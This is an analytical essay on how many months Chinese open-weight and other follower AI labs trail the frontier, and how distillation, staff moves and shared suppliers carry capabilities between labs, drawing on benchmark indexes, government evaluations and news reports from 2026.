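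Ordinary use may be harder still to prepare for. Cloutier and colleagues, at the research firm SemiAnalysis, found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 might beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on their set of benchmarks, only five weeks after Fable 5 came out. They still preferred Fable for their daily work, partly because of the software around it and partly because they consider benchmarks an imperfect substitute for real work. If the lag is longer on real tasks than on public benchmarks, the most widely quoted numbers understate how far behind followers are.

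### Hacking

Cybersecurity has the most independent lag estimates, because governments want to know how long defenders have before anyone can download a capable hacking model. The most detailed public estimate is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). In July 2026 it put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025.

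AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which were four months older. The second was a set of simulated company networks that the model had to break into by itself. The main one takes 32 steps, and AISI thinks a human expert would need about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't a frontier model even when it was released.

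AISI relies less on the network tests because there are fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or just loses track during a long task. But much of recent models' usefulness comes from doing long tasks without supervision, so a longer lag on such tasks would matter well beyond hacking.

V4 Pro's estimated lag also depends heavily on which model it is matched with. On the short tasks, AISI matched it with Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, and estimated a lag of five months. CAISI matched it with GPT-5, from August 2025, and estimated eight. On Epoch AI's general index, all three models are within half a point of each other. The two institutes used different tests, so both may be right. But when successive frontier models score about the same, a tiny change in a follower's score can change its estimated lag by months.

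Other estimates fall in the same range. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes work by Lyptus Research, which tested models on 291 tasks and measured difficulty by how long each would take a human expert. In April 2026 open models were about 5.7 months behind the best closed models. The length of task that the best models could complete with a 50% success rate had also been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, so open models could probably manage tasks about half as long, perhaps an hour and a half when the best closed models could manage three hours.

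In October 2026 Epoch AI published a separate estimate for cybersecurity. Its page *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its cyber index, at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The lag was similar, at seven months, on a test of working out from photographs how someone was assembling IKEA furniture.

It isn't clear whether the cyber lag grew between July and October, because AISI and Epoch AI used different tests and different open-weight models. The six- to seven-month lag in October would fit with followers finding it hard to match two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever seen. AISI had warned that its result didn't predict how soon open-weight models would match those two, and the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched were all older. CAISI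 also found GLM-5.2 well below the strongest closed American models, though it was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out.

### Is catching up getting faster?

Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and ask how long open models took to match the first important closed model of each. They use different benchmarks for each era because old ones become so easy that they no longer separate the best models. They conclude that this time has halved with each era.

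| Era | Closed model | First open model to match it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | about 17 or 20 months |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | updated DeepSeek R1 | 8.5 months |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months |
| Agents (alternative start) | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |

The first figure depends on whether we count from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 or from the following March, when OpenAI began selling GPT-3.5 Turbo to developers. The figure for the last era also depends on the starting point. Cloutier and colleagues start it with Claude Opus 4.5 because most experts they know consider it the first reliable agent, a model that carries out long tasks by itself. But GPT-5.2 came out 17 days later and did better on their own benchmarks. If the last era starts with GPT-5.2 instead, the time fell from 8.5 months to 6, a decline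 of less than a third.

The 8.5-month lag for the reasoning era is about twice as long as DeepSeek's original R1 took to catch up in mathematics. It is longer because Cloutier and colleagues also tested other subjects, in which the original R1 was still behind.

Even if the halving is real, followers may not be getting closer to the frontier. The average time between leading labs' releases fell from 213 days in the first era to 120 in the second and 51 in the third, so the first model of an era is out of date sooner. By the time Kimi K2.6 matched Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Followers also started closer to the leader in the second era, when their first serious attempt fell 12 points short, compared with 36 in the first. The two eras use different benchmarks, so these points are only roughly comparable. The finding that followers take less time to match the model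 that opens an era is fairly secure, but the exact halving rests on three data points, one of which depends on a debatable choice of model.

### The leading American labs

American labs have much better access to advanced chips than Chinese ones, so the lags between them say more about followers that aren't short of computing power. Applying the same calculation to Epoch AI's July scores gives these lags:

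| Model | Developer | Release date | Score | Behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | 19 February 2026 | 155.1 | 2 weeks |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 8 April 2026 | 154.6 | 4 months |
| Grok 4.3 Beta | xAI | 17 April 2026 | 148.9 | 8 months |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | 161.0 | 7 weeks |

Anthropic and Google were within a couple of months of OpenAI, and Meta was about as far behind as Chinese labs are by the lenient rule. xAI was further behind than Moonshot, though its Grok 4 had matched the best score on the index only nine months earlier. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that training Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about 50 times as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro, so plenty of computing power evidently doesn't guarantee that a lab will keep up.

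A Chinese lab can be ahead of an American one on some tasks. According to *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* (Hindustan Times, July 2026), GLM-5.2 was better at agentic work, such as creating software, than anything then available from Google.

Differences of a few weeks are too small for the index to measure. ProPakistani reported in June that Epoch AI had put Fable 5 one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro, giving Anthropic its first lead since Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. In the July scores, GPT-5.5 Pro was 0.3 points ahead. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell by 1.6 points between May and July, more than a month of frontier progress. Epoch AI's scores can show only that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were close in early 2026.

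A more common measure of this competition is how long each model stays on top. GPT-4 led for about a year from March 2023, and the next-longest lead, by o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* also reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and that the median stay at the top was about seven weeks.

These figures make developers' leads look shorter than they are, because a model can lose first place to its own developer's next one. By the July scores, OpenAI's models set every new record from 11 December 2025 to 23 April 2026. Each of the first three records lasted between four and eight weeks, but OpenAI stayed in front for about six months. Its lead was only 0.3 points in February, when Claude Opus 4.6 came out on the same day as GPT-5.3 Codex. The company's lead is the relevant one for judging whether one developer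 could pull ahead.

### Late releases and missing models

A lag based on release dates is only right if both labs wait equally long before releasing a finished model. Otherwise it needs a correction:

lag between finished models = lag between releases + leader's delay − follower's delay

Cloutier and colleagues put the delay between the end of GPT-4's training and its release at 218 days. For Mythos, the model behind Fable 5, they get 114 days, assuming Anthropic finished training it in mid-February 2026. If a leader waits 114 days and a follower waits 30, a five-month lag between releases means a lag of nearly eight months between finished models. Followers have less reason to wait, since a model that only matches what is already on sale creates few new dangers and loses value quickly.

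This correction lengthens the lags but doesn't obviously undo the trend that Cloutier and colleagues found. If delays have shortened since GPT-4, older lags need the larger correction. Open-weight models add a smaller ambiguity because they can have two release dates. For example, Moonshot offered Kimi K3 online on 16 July and planned to publish the weights later that month.

Models that a lab never releases, or shows only to partners, are usually missing from these comparisons. Epoch AI can score only models with enough public results, and it gives this as a second reason its estimate may be too short.

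Some biases make open-weight models look further behind than they are. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated these models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. Poor hosting also makes them look weaker. These biases seem smaller than the ones that favour followers, so the true lag for open-weight models in mid-2026 was probably nearer to eight months than to four.

Followers are months behind, rather than weeks or years, by every method here. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* (December 2026), Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, emphasizes that evaluations over the past year have consistently found Chinese models behind, yet many people in Washington still talk as if China were about to overtake. Whether the gap is growing or shrinking is much less certain. CAISI sees the gap between the US and China widening, the testing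 firm Artificial Analysis found it roughly steady, and AISI found it narrowing for hacking.

### November and December 2026

Followers looked closest in the summer. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Kimi K3 within three points of Claude Fable 5 on its index of general ability, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol within one. In September, Mozilla, which makes Firefox and campaigns for open-source software, estimated that China's open-weight models were about four months behind, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* in Tom's Hardware.

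By late November, a three-point gap had grown to 18 points. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, 47. Part of the increase comes from the index itself, because Artificial Analysis had revised its method in the meantime and added tests on which Chinese models do worse. New American models account for some of the rest.

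Tom's Hardware suggests that the lag could grow from Mozilla's range of three to six months to about nine. The US government has tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese companies through data centres elsewhere in Asia, and Z.ai has reportedly postponed releases as a result. American labs have also made distillation harder. Nine months is a projection of the effect of these measures, and nobody has yet measured a general lag that long on a public index. It is plausible, though, because private tests already showed a lag of eight to ten months in the spring. Postponed releases would also lengthen the measured lag by a day for every day that followers publish nothing better, and a single strong release could then cut it by months.

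Recent tests of particular skills give very different results. On Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, which tests models on tax work, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 10.8% of attempts, GLM-5.3 passed 0.4% and Kimi K3 passed none. An attempt passes only if it scores at least 95% on the marking scheme, so a moderate difference in quality can produce a huge difference in pass rates. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed only 4.8%, although few people would say OpenAI is far behind.

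The testing company Vals found a much smaller gap in simulated break-ins to company networks. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports that a restricted OpenAI model achieved about 81% of the objectives and an open-weight DeepSeek model 73%. In the harder of the two scenarios, which required getting from one company's network into another's, OpenAI's model achieved 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's achieved 21. DeepSeek's attempts cost $2 to $3 each, compared with $17 to $46 for OpenAI's, so an attacker could make several attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with OpenAI's.

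## How much of catching up is distillation?

A US official told Reuters that Washington sees large-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Nobody has directly measured how much of the narrowing is due to distillation. The best evidence comes from experiments in which labs distilled their own models, and from an American company's counts of how often rivals used its models.

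### Training on another model's answers

In the usual form of distillation, a developer sends a strong model (the teacher) a large number of questions and saves the answers. The developer throws out the bad answers, often with the help of a verifier, and trains its own model (the student) on the rest. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a saved answer, training makes the teacher's next token more likely by reducing this error:

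error = −log(student's probability for the token the teacher wrote)

A developer that has the teacher itself can use more information. Before writing each token, a model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the student can learn to match them all:

error = −sum over all tokens of [teacher's probability × log(student's probability)]

Suppose the text so far is "take this medicine with". The teacher gives "food" a probability of 60%, "water" 30% and "milk" 10%, while the student gives them 50%, 20% and 30%. If the teacher writes "food", training on the text makes "food" more likely and both alternatives less likely. Training on the full probabilities makes "water" more likely too, because the student had rated it too low. A student trained only on text would need many samples to learn the same thing. Epoch AI points out that "distillation" originally meant only training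 on the full probabilities.

Customers of a closed model get its text and at most the probabilities of a few likely tokens, so a rival normally has to use the text. The model's owner has no such limit. Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that Google distils its Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models to offer customers something faster and cheaper. Meta trained some of its Llama 4 models alongside a much larger one that was still being trained, which an outsider could hardly do.

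### Why copying costs less than reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute because the model has to find good answers by itself. Suppose it solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts. If it makes 16 attempts at a time, as R1-Zero did in DeepSeek's training, about 98% of the groups would contain no right answer, and the model would learn nothing from them. At 5,000 tokens an attempt, it would write about 5 million tokens for each success. A teacher model that can already solve the problem supplies a worked solution in 5,000 tokens.

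The worked solution also gives the student more to learn from. In this kind of reinforcement learning, the model gets one reward for the whole answer and no indication of which steps were good, whereas a distilled answer provides a target at every token. The follower also avoids paying for the experiments that went into the teacher's training.

These savings apply to a growing part of the leaders' costs. American firms now use more than half of their computing power for techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from 5% in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times.

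### R1 and the Qwen models

DeepSeek tested distillation by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. The examples averaged around 5,000 tokens each, or about 4 billion in total. Epoch AI describes the experiment as using R1's full output probabilities for each token, but DeepSeek's paper on R1 describes ordinary training on written samples, which an outsider with the same samples could also have done.

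Epoch AI compares the results on AIME, the MATH benchmark, and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions with four options each. R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token.

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
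| Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 32-billion-parameter model is the most informative, because DeepSeek tried both distillation and reinforcement learning on a Qwen model of that size. Reinforcement learning raised its AIME score to 47%, or 50% with DAPO's improvements, while distillation raised it to 72.6%. For a follower with a medium-sized model and access to a good teacher, distillation worked better than repeating the teacher's training.

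Smaller students scored far below R1, though the gap was much narrower on the easiest test. The smallest student's score was 86% of R1's on MATH but only 36% of R1's on AIME. It scored 33.8% on GPQA Diamond, only about 9 points above the 25% expected from guessing. A small model has little room for knowledge of physics, chemistry and biology, but a few ways of working through a problem can raise its score on many mathematics questions.

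These experiments probably overstate how well distillation works in general. All three tests have answers that are easy to check, and R1's reasoning was fully visible, unlike that of the leading closed models. Qwen models also respond unusually well to mathematics training, as the experiments with random rewards showed. Hindustan Times cites a study published in July 2026 in which the score of a small model trained by DeepSeek rose from 14.6% to 45.8% on a mathematics test. But that model also learned from 800,000 examples, so the result may well come from the same set of experiments.

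### Epoch AI's estimate of the saving

Epoch AI weakly concludes from this and other evidence that distillation can cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability several-fold. The Qwen results alone would suggest that distillation reduces the pretraining needed to reach a given score by several times for GPQA and by at least a hundred times for MATH. A reduction that varies so much between two tests is weak evidence about ability in general, so Epoch AI also looked for models that did well across many subjects.

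Olmo 3, an open model trained partly by distillation, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it can account for at most a sixfold reduction in training tokens. OpenAI distilled its "mini" models from models that probably have several times as many parameters. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, but the mini models are often much worse on questions that depend on recalling facts.

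Using fewer tokens is a different saving from using fewer parameters, and neither can be easily converted into a saving in computing power. OpenAI also had full access to its own teacher model, which a rival wouldn't have. Distilled models may also be unusually well tuned to popular benchmarks, which would exaggerate the saving in all these comparisons.

Epoch AI thinks that even a several-fold saving from distillation would not make up for having a tenth of the leaders' computing power. It would still narrow that disadvantage more than a follower could expect from copying published methods, because leaders can copy followers' methods too.

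### The accusations of 2026

Whether rivals trained on the outputs of American models was largely a matter of rumour until 2026. Some Chinese models occasionally identified themselves as Claude or ChatGPT, and researchers compared models' most common words and phrases to guess which had been trained on another's outputs. These comparisons suggested that DeepSeek had switched from OpenAI's outputs to Google's. This is weak evidence, because the web contains so much AI-written text that any developer might collect some by accident.

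Anthropic published its first detailed accusations on 23 February 2026. Of the 16 million exchanges it had counted, it attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic caught it, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. OpenAI made similar accusations against DeepSeek and other Chinese companies that month, as Yusuf Mahmood told a US House committee.

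In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave much larger figures. The daily averages in this table are totals divided by the number of days, and those for Alibaba and Moonshot are based on the assumption that their campaigns lasted from the start of May to the end of July.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
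| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

These total about 190 million. Anthropic also accused SenseTime of buying records of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax of setting up a service to collect them.

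That total is a poor guide to how much training data the companies got. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers its answers. It found that Moonshot had saved at least some of these exchanges, but doesn't say how many went into training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up data it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its reinforcement learning environments. On the other hand, the total may leave out some exchanges, because Anthropic can count only those it detects on its own models.

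Several companies used Claude to grade answers as well as write them. DeepSeek had it grade work against rubrics, and Zhipu and Xiaomi had it judge their models' outputs. For tasks without an answer key, a good grader is one of the hardest things for a lab that is behind to build, but it can get one immediately by using a rival's model.

On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and think the Chinese government probably knew about it. They allege that Moonshot used 18 American models, including Claude Fable 5, to train Kimi K2 and K3, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI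 models*. Kimi K3 came out five weeks after Fable 5, so Moonshot could have added Fable's answers late in training but could hardly have built the whole model around them.

The agencies also object to the figure of about $5.6 million for DeepSeek's training cost, because it leaves out what the company spent on distilled data. The criticism is fair, though they give no estimate of that spending in their summary.

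Calling distillation "core" seems too strong for R1, one of the models the agencies name, because R1-Zero had already learned to reason without any worked examples. Distillation may have contributed more to the base model, V3. Outsiders can't check DeepSeek's statement that any answers from OpenAI's models in V3's pretraining data got there by accident, or the agencies' account of organised campaigns to train both models.

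US officials have described the results of distillation differently. In an April memo, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that distilled models can appear to match American ones on select benchmarks, as ASIS International reports. By September, the acting head of CISA, Nick Andersen, was warning that distillation threatened to close the gap altogether, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). Both descriptions can be true of different skills, but Kratsios's suggests that distillation does less than it seems to.

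### What Chinese documents and officials say

Reuters found evidence independent of the accusers by reviewing more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. It concluded that distillation had spread from universities into ordinary industrial use. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described choosing about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turning them into 10,750 examples in two languages to train a Qwen model. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese.

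These projects were small and public. They show that using American models this way was normal, but we can't infer much from them about how far the practice contributed to the best Chinese models. In official documents, the Chinese government encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but does not tell companies to distil American models.

None of the six companies answered requests for comment on the agencies' advisory. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that Chinese embassy spokesman Liu Chang called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. Beijing has said that many AI companies use distillation and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*. In private talks in July, Chinese officials defended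 distillation as a standard technique. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese officials were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft but made no firm commitments.

Much of this reply is about whether distillation is legitimate, not how much it helps. Distillation is legal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' outputs to train competitors. Anthropic wants Congress to ban industrial-scale distillation, and has a commercial interest in the outcome. Anthropic's critics say that American labs also trained on other people's work without asking.

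### Would the lag double without it?

Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington estimates that the gap between Chinese and American models could almost double without distillation. Hindustan Times, which reports the estimate, puts the current gap at three to six months. It gives no calculation behind Khan's figure, so the estimate is best treated as an informed guess.

A rough calculation shows what would have to be true for Khan to be right. If distillation reduces the computing power a follower needs, losing it sets the follower back by the time the frontier takes to grow by the same factor:

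extra lag in years = log(saving) ÷ log(yearly growth in the frontier's effective compute)

If the frontier's effective compute grows tenfold a year, an extra three months of lag corresponds to a 1.8-fold saving in compute, and an extra six months to a 3.2-fold saving. Epoch AI's "several-fold" saving is about 3.2-fold or more, so Khan's estimate is plausible. If growth were slower, the same saving would correspond to a longer lag.

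The effect would probably be smaller than this suggests. Followers that lost access to American models would do more reinforcement learning of their own or distill the best open-weight model instead. DeepSeek matched o1 in mathematics about four months after o1-preview came out, even though OpenAI hid o1's reasoning from the start.

Experts disagree about whether distillation will become more or less important. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, credits constant distillation for much of open models' ability to keep up, but expects it to matter less as reinforcement learning grows, because models now learn more from experience than from a teacher. Cost is a reason to expect the opposite, since the more a leader spends on reinforcement learning, the more a follower saves by copying the result.

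Lambert's point is strongest for long tasks. A student model trained only on a teacher's successful attempts hasn't learned to recover from mistakes the teacher would never make, and in a task with hundreds of steps it will soon make one. It has to practise recovering from its own errors. But a distilled student is much more capable when it starts that practice, so far fewer of its attempts are hopeless. Followers will most likely use both distillation and practice, which fits Anthropic's account of rivals using Claude to write tasks and mark answers for their own reinforcement learning.

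### Defences

Anthropic has focused on protecting the reasoning that Claude writes before it answers, which is the most useful material for training a student model. Claude now provides summaries instead of the full reasoning, and Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes new limits on what developers can change in a conversation that contains that reasoning. The company also runs classifiers to detect extraction attempts, asks suspicious users to verify their identity, and bans accounts. Since 24 September it has charged for some of the requests it blocks, so a failed attempt can cost money.

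On 12 October, Anthropic said that its new safeguards had cut the number of reasoning tokens distillers were extracting by 90% to 99%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. It also said that the safeguards wrongly blocked fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* notes that these results come from internal evaluations, and that Anthropic doesn't know how long the defences will hold. The token figures also exclude any extraction that Anthropic didn't detect.

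A 99% cut might still leave a useful amount of data. If it applied equally to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, 1.5 million would remain, nearly twice the number of examples DeepSeek used to train the Qwen models. Matching a frontier model across many subjects takes far more data than that, so the cut should make it harder, but the remaining data could perhaps be enough for a follower that wants one valuable skill. Data that companies collected before October is also still useful to them.

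Distillers can also turn to another company's models. Anthropic says Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills before releasing GLM-5.3, gave up because of Fable's safeguards, and switched to an older Claude model and another American lab's best model, whose protections it considered weaker. One lab's defences therefore do much less to prevent distillation if its competitors don't have similar ones.

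The US agencies recommend stronger identity checks and sharing information between companies. They also suggest giving suspected distillers altered answers, or answers from a weaker model, without telling them. The Next Web objects that customers who are wrongly suspected would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. Hindustan Times reports that defences might also cost Anthropic about 5% to 7% of its revenue.

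The gap was wider in November, but we can't yet tell how much of the difference came from these measures and how much from the chip restrictions and the changes to the index.

### Can a distiller overtake its teacher?

Zhang Yiming, who founded ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, told its AI division in July 2026 not to distil other companies' models. AI Under Heaven cites the Chinese outlet LatePost, which paraphrased Zhang as saying that distillation merely replicates what Claude can already do, and that it would let ByteDance keep closing the gap but make it hard to "truly surpass" the leaders. Zhang accepted that stopping was causing ByteDance to fall behind. The company has plenty of other income, so it can tolerate a weaker model for a while better than most of its rivals can.

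The decision is ambiguous evidence. The Information reported a different motive, to avoid angering the White House. ByteDance had also banned distilling closed models since 2023, so it is unclear how much changed in July. If the company did fall behind as a result, that supports the view that distillation helps followers catch up. The decision could show that giving up distillation helps a lab get ahead only if ByteDance eventually gets ahead.

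Zhang's reasoning is right about a lab that only imitates, because the teacher's answers contain few examples of anything the teacher can't do. Even then, a student model can do slightly better than its teacher's average by training only on answers that passed a verifier, or by combining the strengths of several teachers.

A lab that adds its own reinforcement learning isn't limited to the level of the model it distills. The original AlphaGo began by imitating strong human players and then surpassed them through self-play. Similarly, a lab could use distillation to get near the frontier with less computing power, then use what it saved to go further. Epoch AI also thinks catching up makes it easier to leap ahead later.

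In practice, time and equipment hold a follower back. It can't start learning from a model until it has access to it, and Epoch AI suggests that a new training run might then take three months, during which the leader keeps advancing. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index in July but dropped to ninth by September as newer American models came out. To do better, a follower needs chips and systems for large-scale reinforcement learning. Researchers at Chinese labs told Hindustan Times that distillers may lack the sophisticated infrastructure needed for AI that builds its own successors.

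Dependence may also affect what a lab tries to do. Chinese labs have made original advances, particularly in efficiency, but AI Under Heaven argues that the labs mostly use these advances to build products like the American ones. A source told the newsletter that DeepSeek might have been working on self-driving cars if its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, had not concluded from ChatGPT that language models were a good bet. Liang said in 2024 that China would "forever be a follower" unless it became more original. Distillation is only part of that problem, since a lab can follow a rival's agenda without copying its outputs.

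AI Under Heaven and Hindustan Times both suggest that if American labs slowed down, Chinese labs would too. But they would slow down only to the extent that their progress depends on copying new American models, and R1-Zero shows that some of it doesn't. A leading lab can also limit distillation without slowing its research, by not releasing its strongest model to the public. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the general public couldn't use.

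## How do staff moves, publications and shared suppliers carry methods between labs?

A lab can keep its best model private and decide how much of its research to publish, but it has limited control over the people who built the model, who can leave, and over its training data suppliers, which can sell to other labs. A follower that learns from departing staff, papers or suppliers can pick up methods as well as capabilities, and may then be able to improve its models without further help.

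### What researchers know that papers leave out

A researcher's memory of failed experiments can save a new employer weeks of work. Suppose a lab has ten plausible ways to stop a training run from becoming unstable, only one of them works, and each takes two weeks to test. Trying them one at a time in random order takes 11 weeks on average. A new colleague who remembers the answer cuts that to two weeks, and one who remembers only three of the failures cuts it to eight. A lab with enough chips could test all ten at once, so the new colleague would save it computing power rather than time.

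Researchers who change labs also remember training settings that papers leave out. The teams that rebuilt AlphaGo Zero and DeepSeek's reasoning training had to work out missing details, and someone who had worked on the original system could have saved them much of that work.

Debugging skill is harder to write down. When a training run that costs millions of dollars starts to go wrong, someone has to work out whether the data, the software or a faulty chip is to blame, and whether to stop the run. People learn this mostly from experience. The skill also stays useful longer than any particular setting, which a lab may replace within months.

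### Did the labs that hired catch up?

Several people who wrote the GPT-3 paper left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. They probably had a model about as good as GPT-3 after roughly six months, but this is a guess because Anthropic did not sell access to a model until 2023. If so, the new company took about as long as DeepMind had taken with Gopher. The founders already knew how to build such a model, so they must have spent most of the six months raising money, getting chips and rewriting software.

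Meta was an established company with money and chips when it hired people from several labs, and DeepSeek had published its recipe for reasoning training in January 2025. Yet Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta released that April, was not a reasoning model and did poorly. That summer, Meta invested about $14 billion in Scale AI, which prepares training data, and made Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, head of a new AI unit. The Decoder's *Meta hires two more leading OpenAI researchers for its superalignment team* (2025) cites reports that Meta offered top researchers up to $300 million over four years and made at least ten of the offers to people at OpenAI.

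Meta clearly wanted people with experience in reasoning models. Windows Central's *Mark Zuckerberg announces Meta Superintelligence Labs* reproduces the memo in which Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, introduced the new staff and listed what each had built. Trapit Bansal, for example, had helped create OpenAI's series of reasoning models, and others had worked on o3 and o4-mini. More than a dozen former OpenAI employees joined within two months, according to Fortune (2025). One of them, Shengjia Zhao, became the new lab's chief scientist. OpenAI had listed Zhao among just over 20 "foundational researchers" on o1.

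Nine months after the memo, Meta released Muse Spark. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* reports that it scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 18 for Llama 4 Maverick, and that only models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic did better. Meta admitted that it was still weak at coding and long agentic tasks, and Epoch AI's scores put it four months behind the frontier. Muse Wonder Full followed in October 2026. It scored 56 on the Artificial Analysis index, between OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the frontier*. Meta had more or less caught up on this index about 15 months after the hiring, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 in late November.

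It is hard to say how much of this was due to the new staff. Meta says in *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) that it spent nine months rebuilding its pretraining, after which it could match Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing power, an estimate it extrapolated from small models. If the figure is even roughly right, Meta caught up in large part through better methods, not just by buying chips. But Griffin (2026) notes in *Meta says new Muse model reaches AI frontier after aggressive push* that Zuckerberg also committed hundreds of billions of dollars to infrastructure over the same period. Other labs' published research had also advanced. And the best-known hires from OpenAI specialized in reasoning, whereas Meta's most impressive figure is for pretraining.

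Judging by the timing, I think hiring was a fairly slow way to catch up, and I would think so for almost any split of the credit.

DeepSeek matched o1 in mathematics within about four months because it already had a strong base model and needed to add only one step, whereas Meta's new staff had to rebuild most of the system first.

Other labs have also lost people to their rivals. Of the researchers and other staff who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, according to figures from the data firm Zeki in Fortune's *Google DeepMind losing talent to rival AI labs, startups, new data show* (2026). Such losses don't necessarily set a lab back, because people who leave take what the team knows to their new employer, but the colleagues who stay still know it too. OpenAI set every new record on Epoch AI's index between December 2025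 and April 2026, after losing more than a dozen people to Meta.

### What the law allows

A non-compete agreement forbids employees to join a competitor for some time after they leave. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters, refuses to enforce nearly all of these agreements, so a researcher can leave one of these companies on a Friday and start at another on Monday.

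British courts will enforce a non-compete they consider reasonable. This matters mainly for Google DeepMind, which is based in London and, as Windows Central reports, has used aggressive non-competes with up to a year of paid leave. A year is longer than most of the lags between labs that outsiders now measure. When a researcher starts a new job after a full year away, followers will probably have matched whatever the old lab could do when the researcher left, though the researcher's debugging skill will still be useful.

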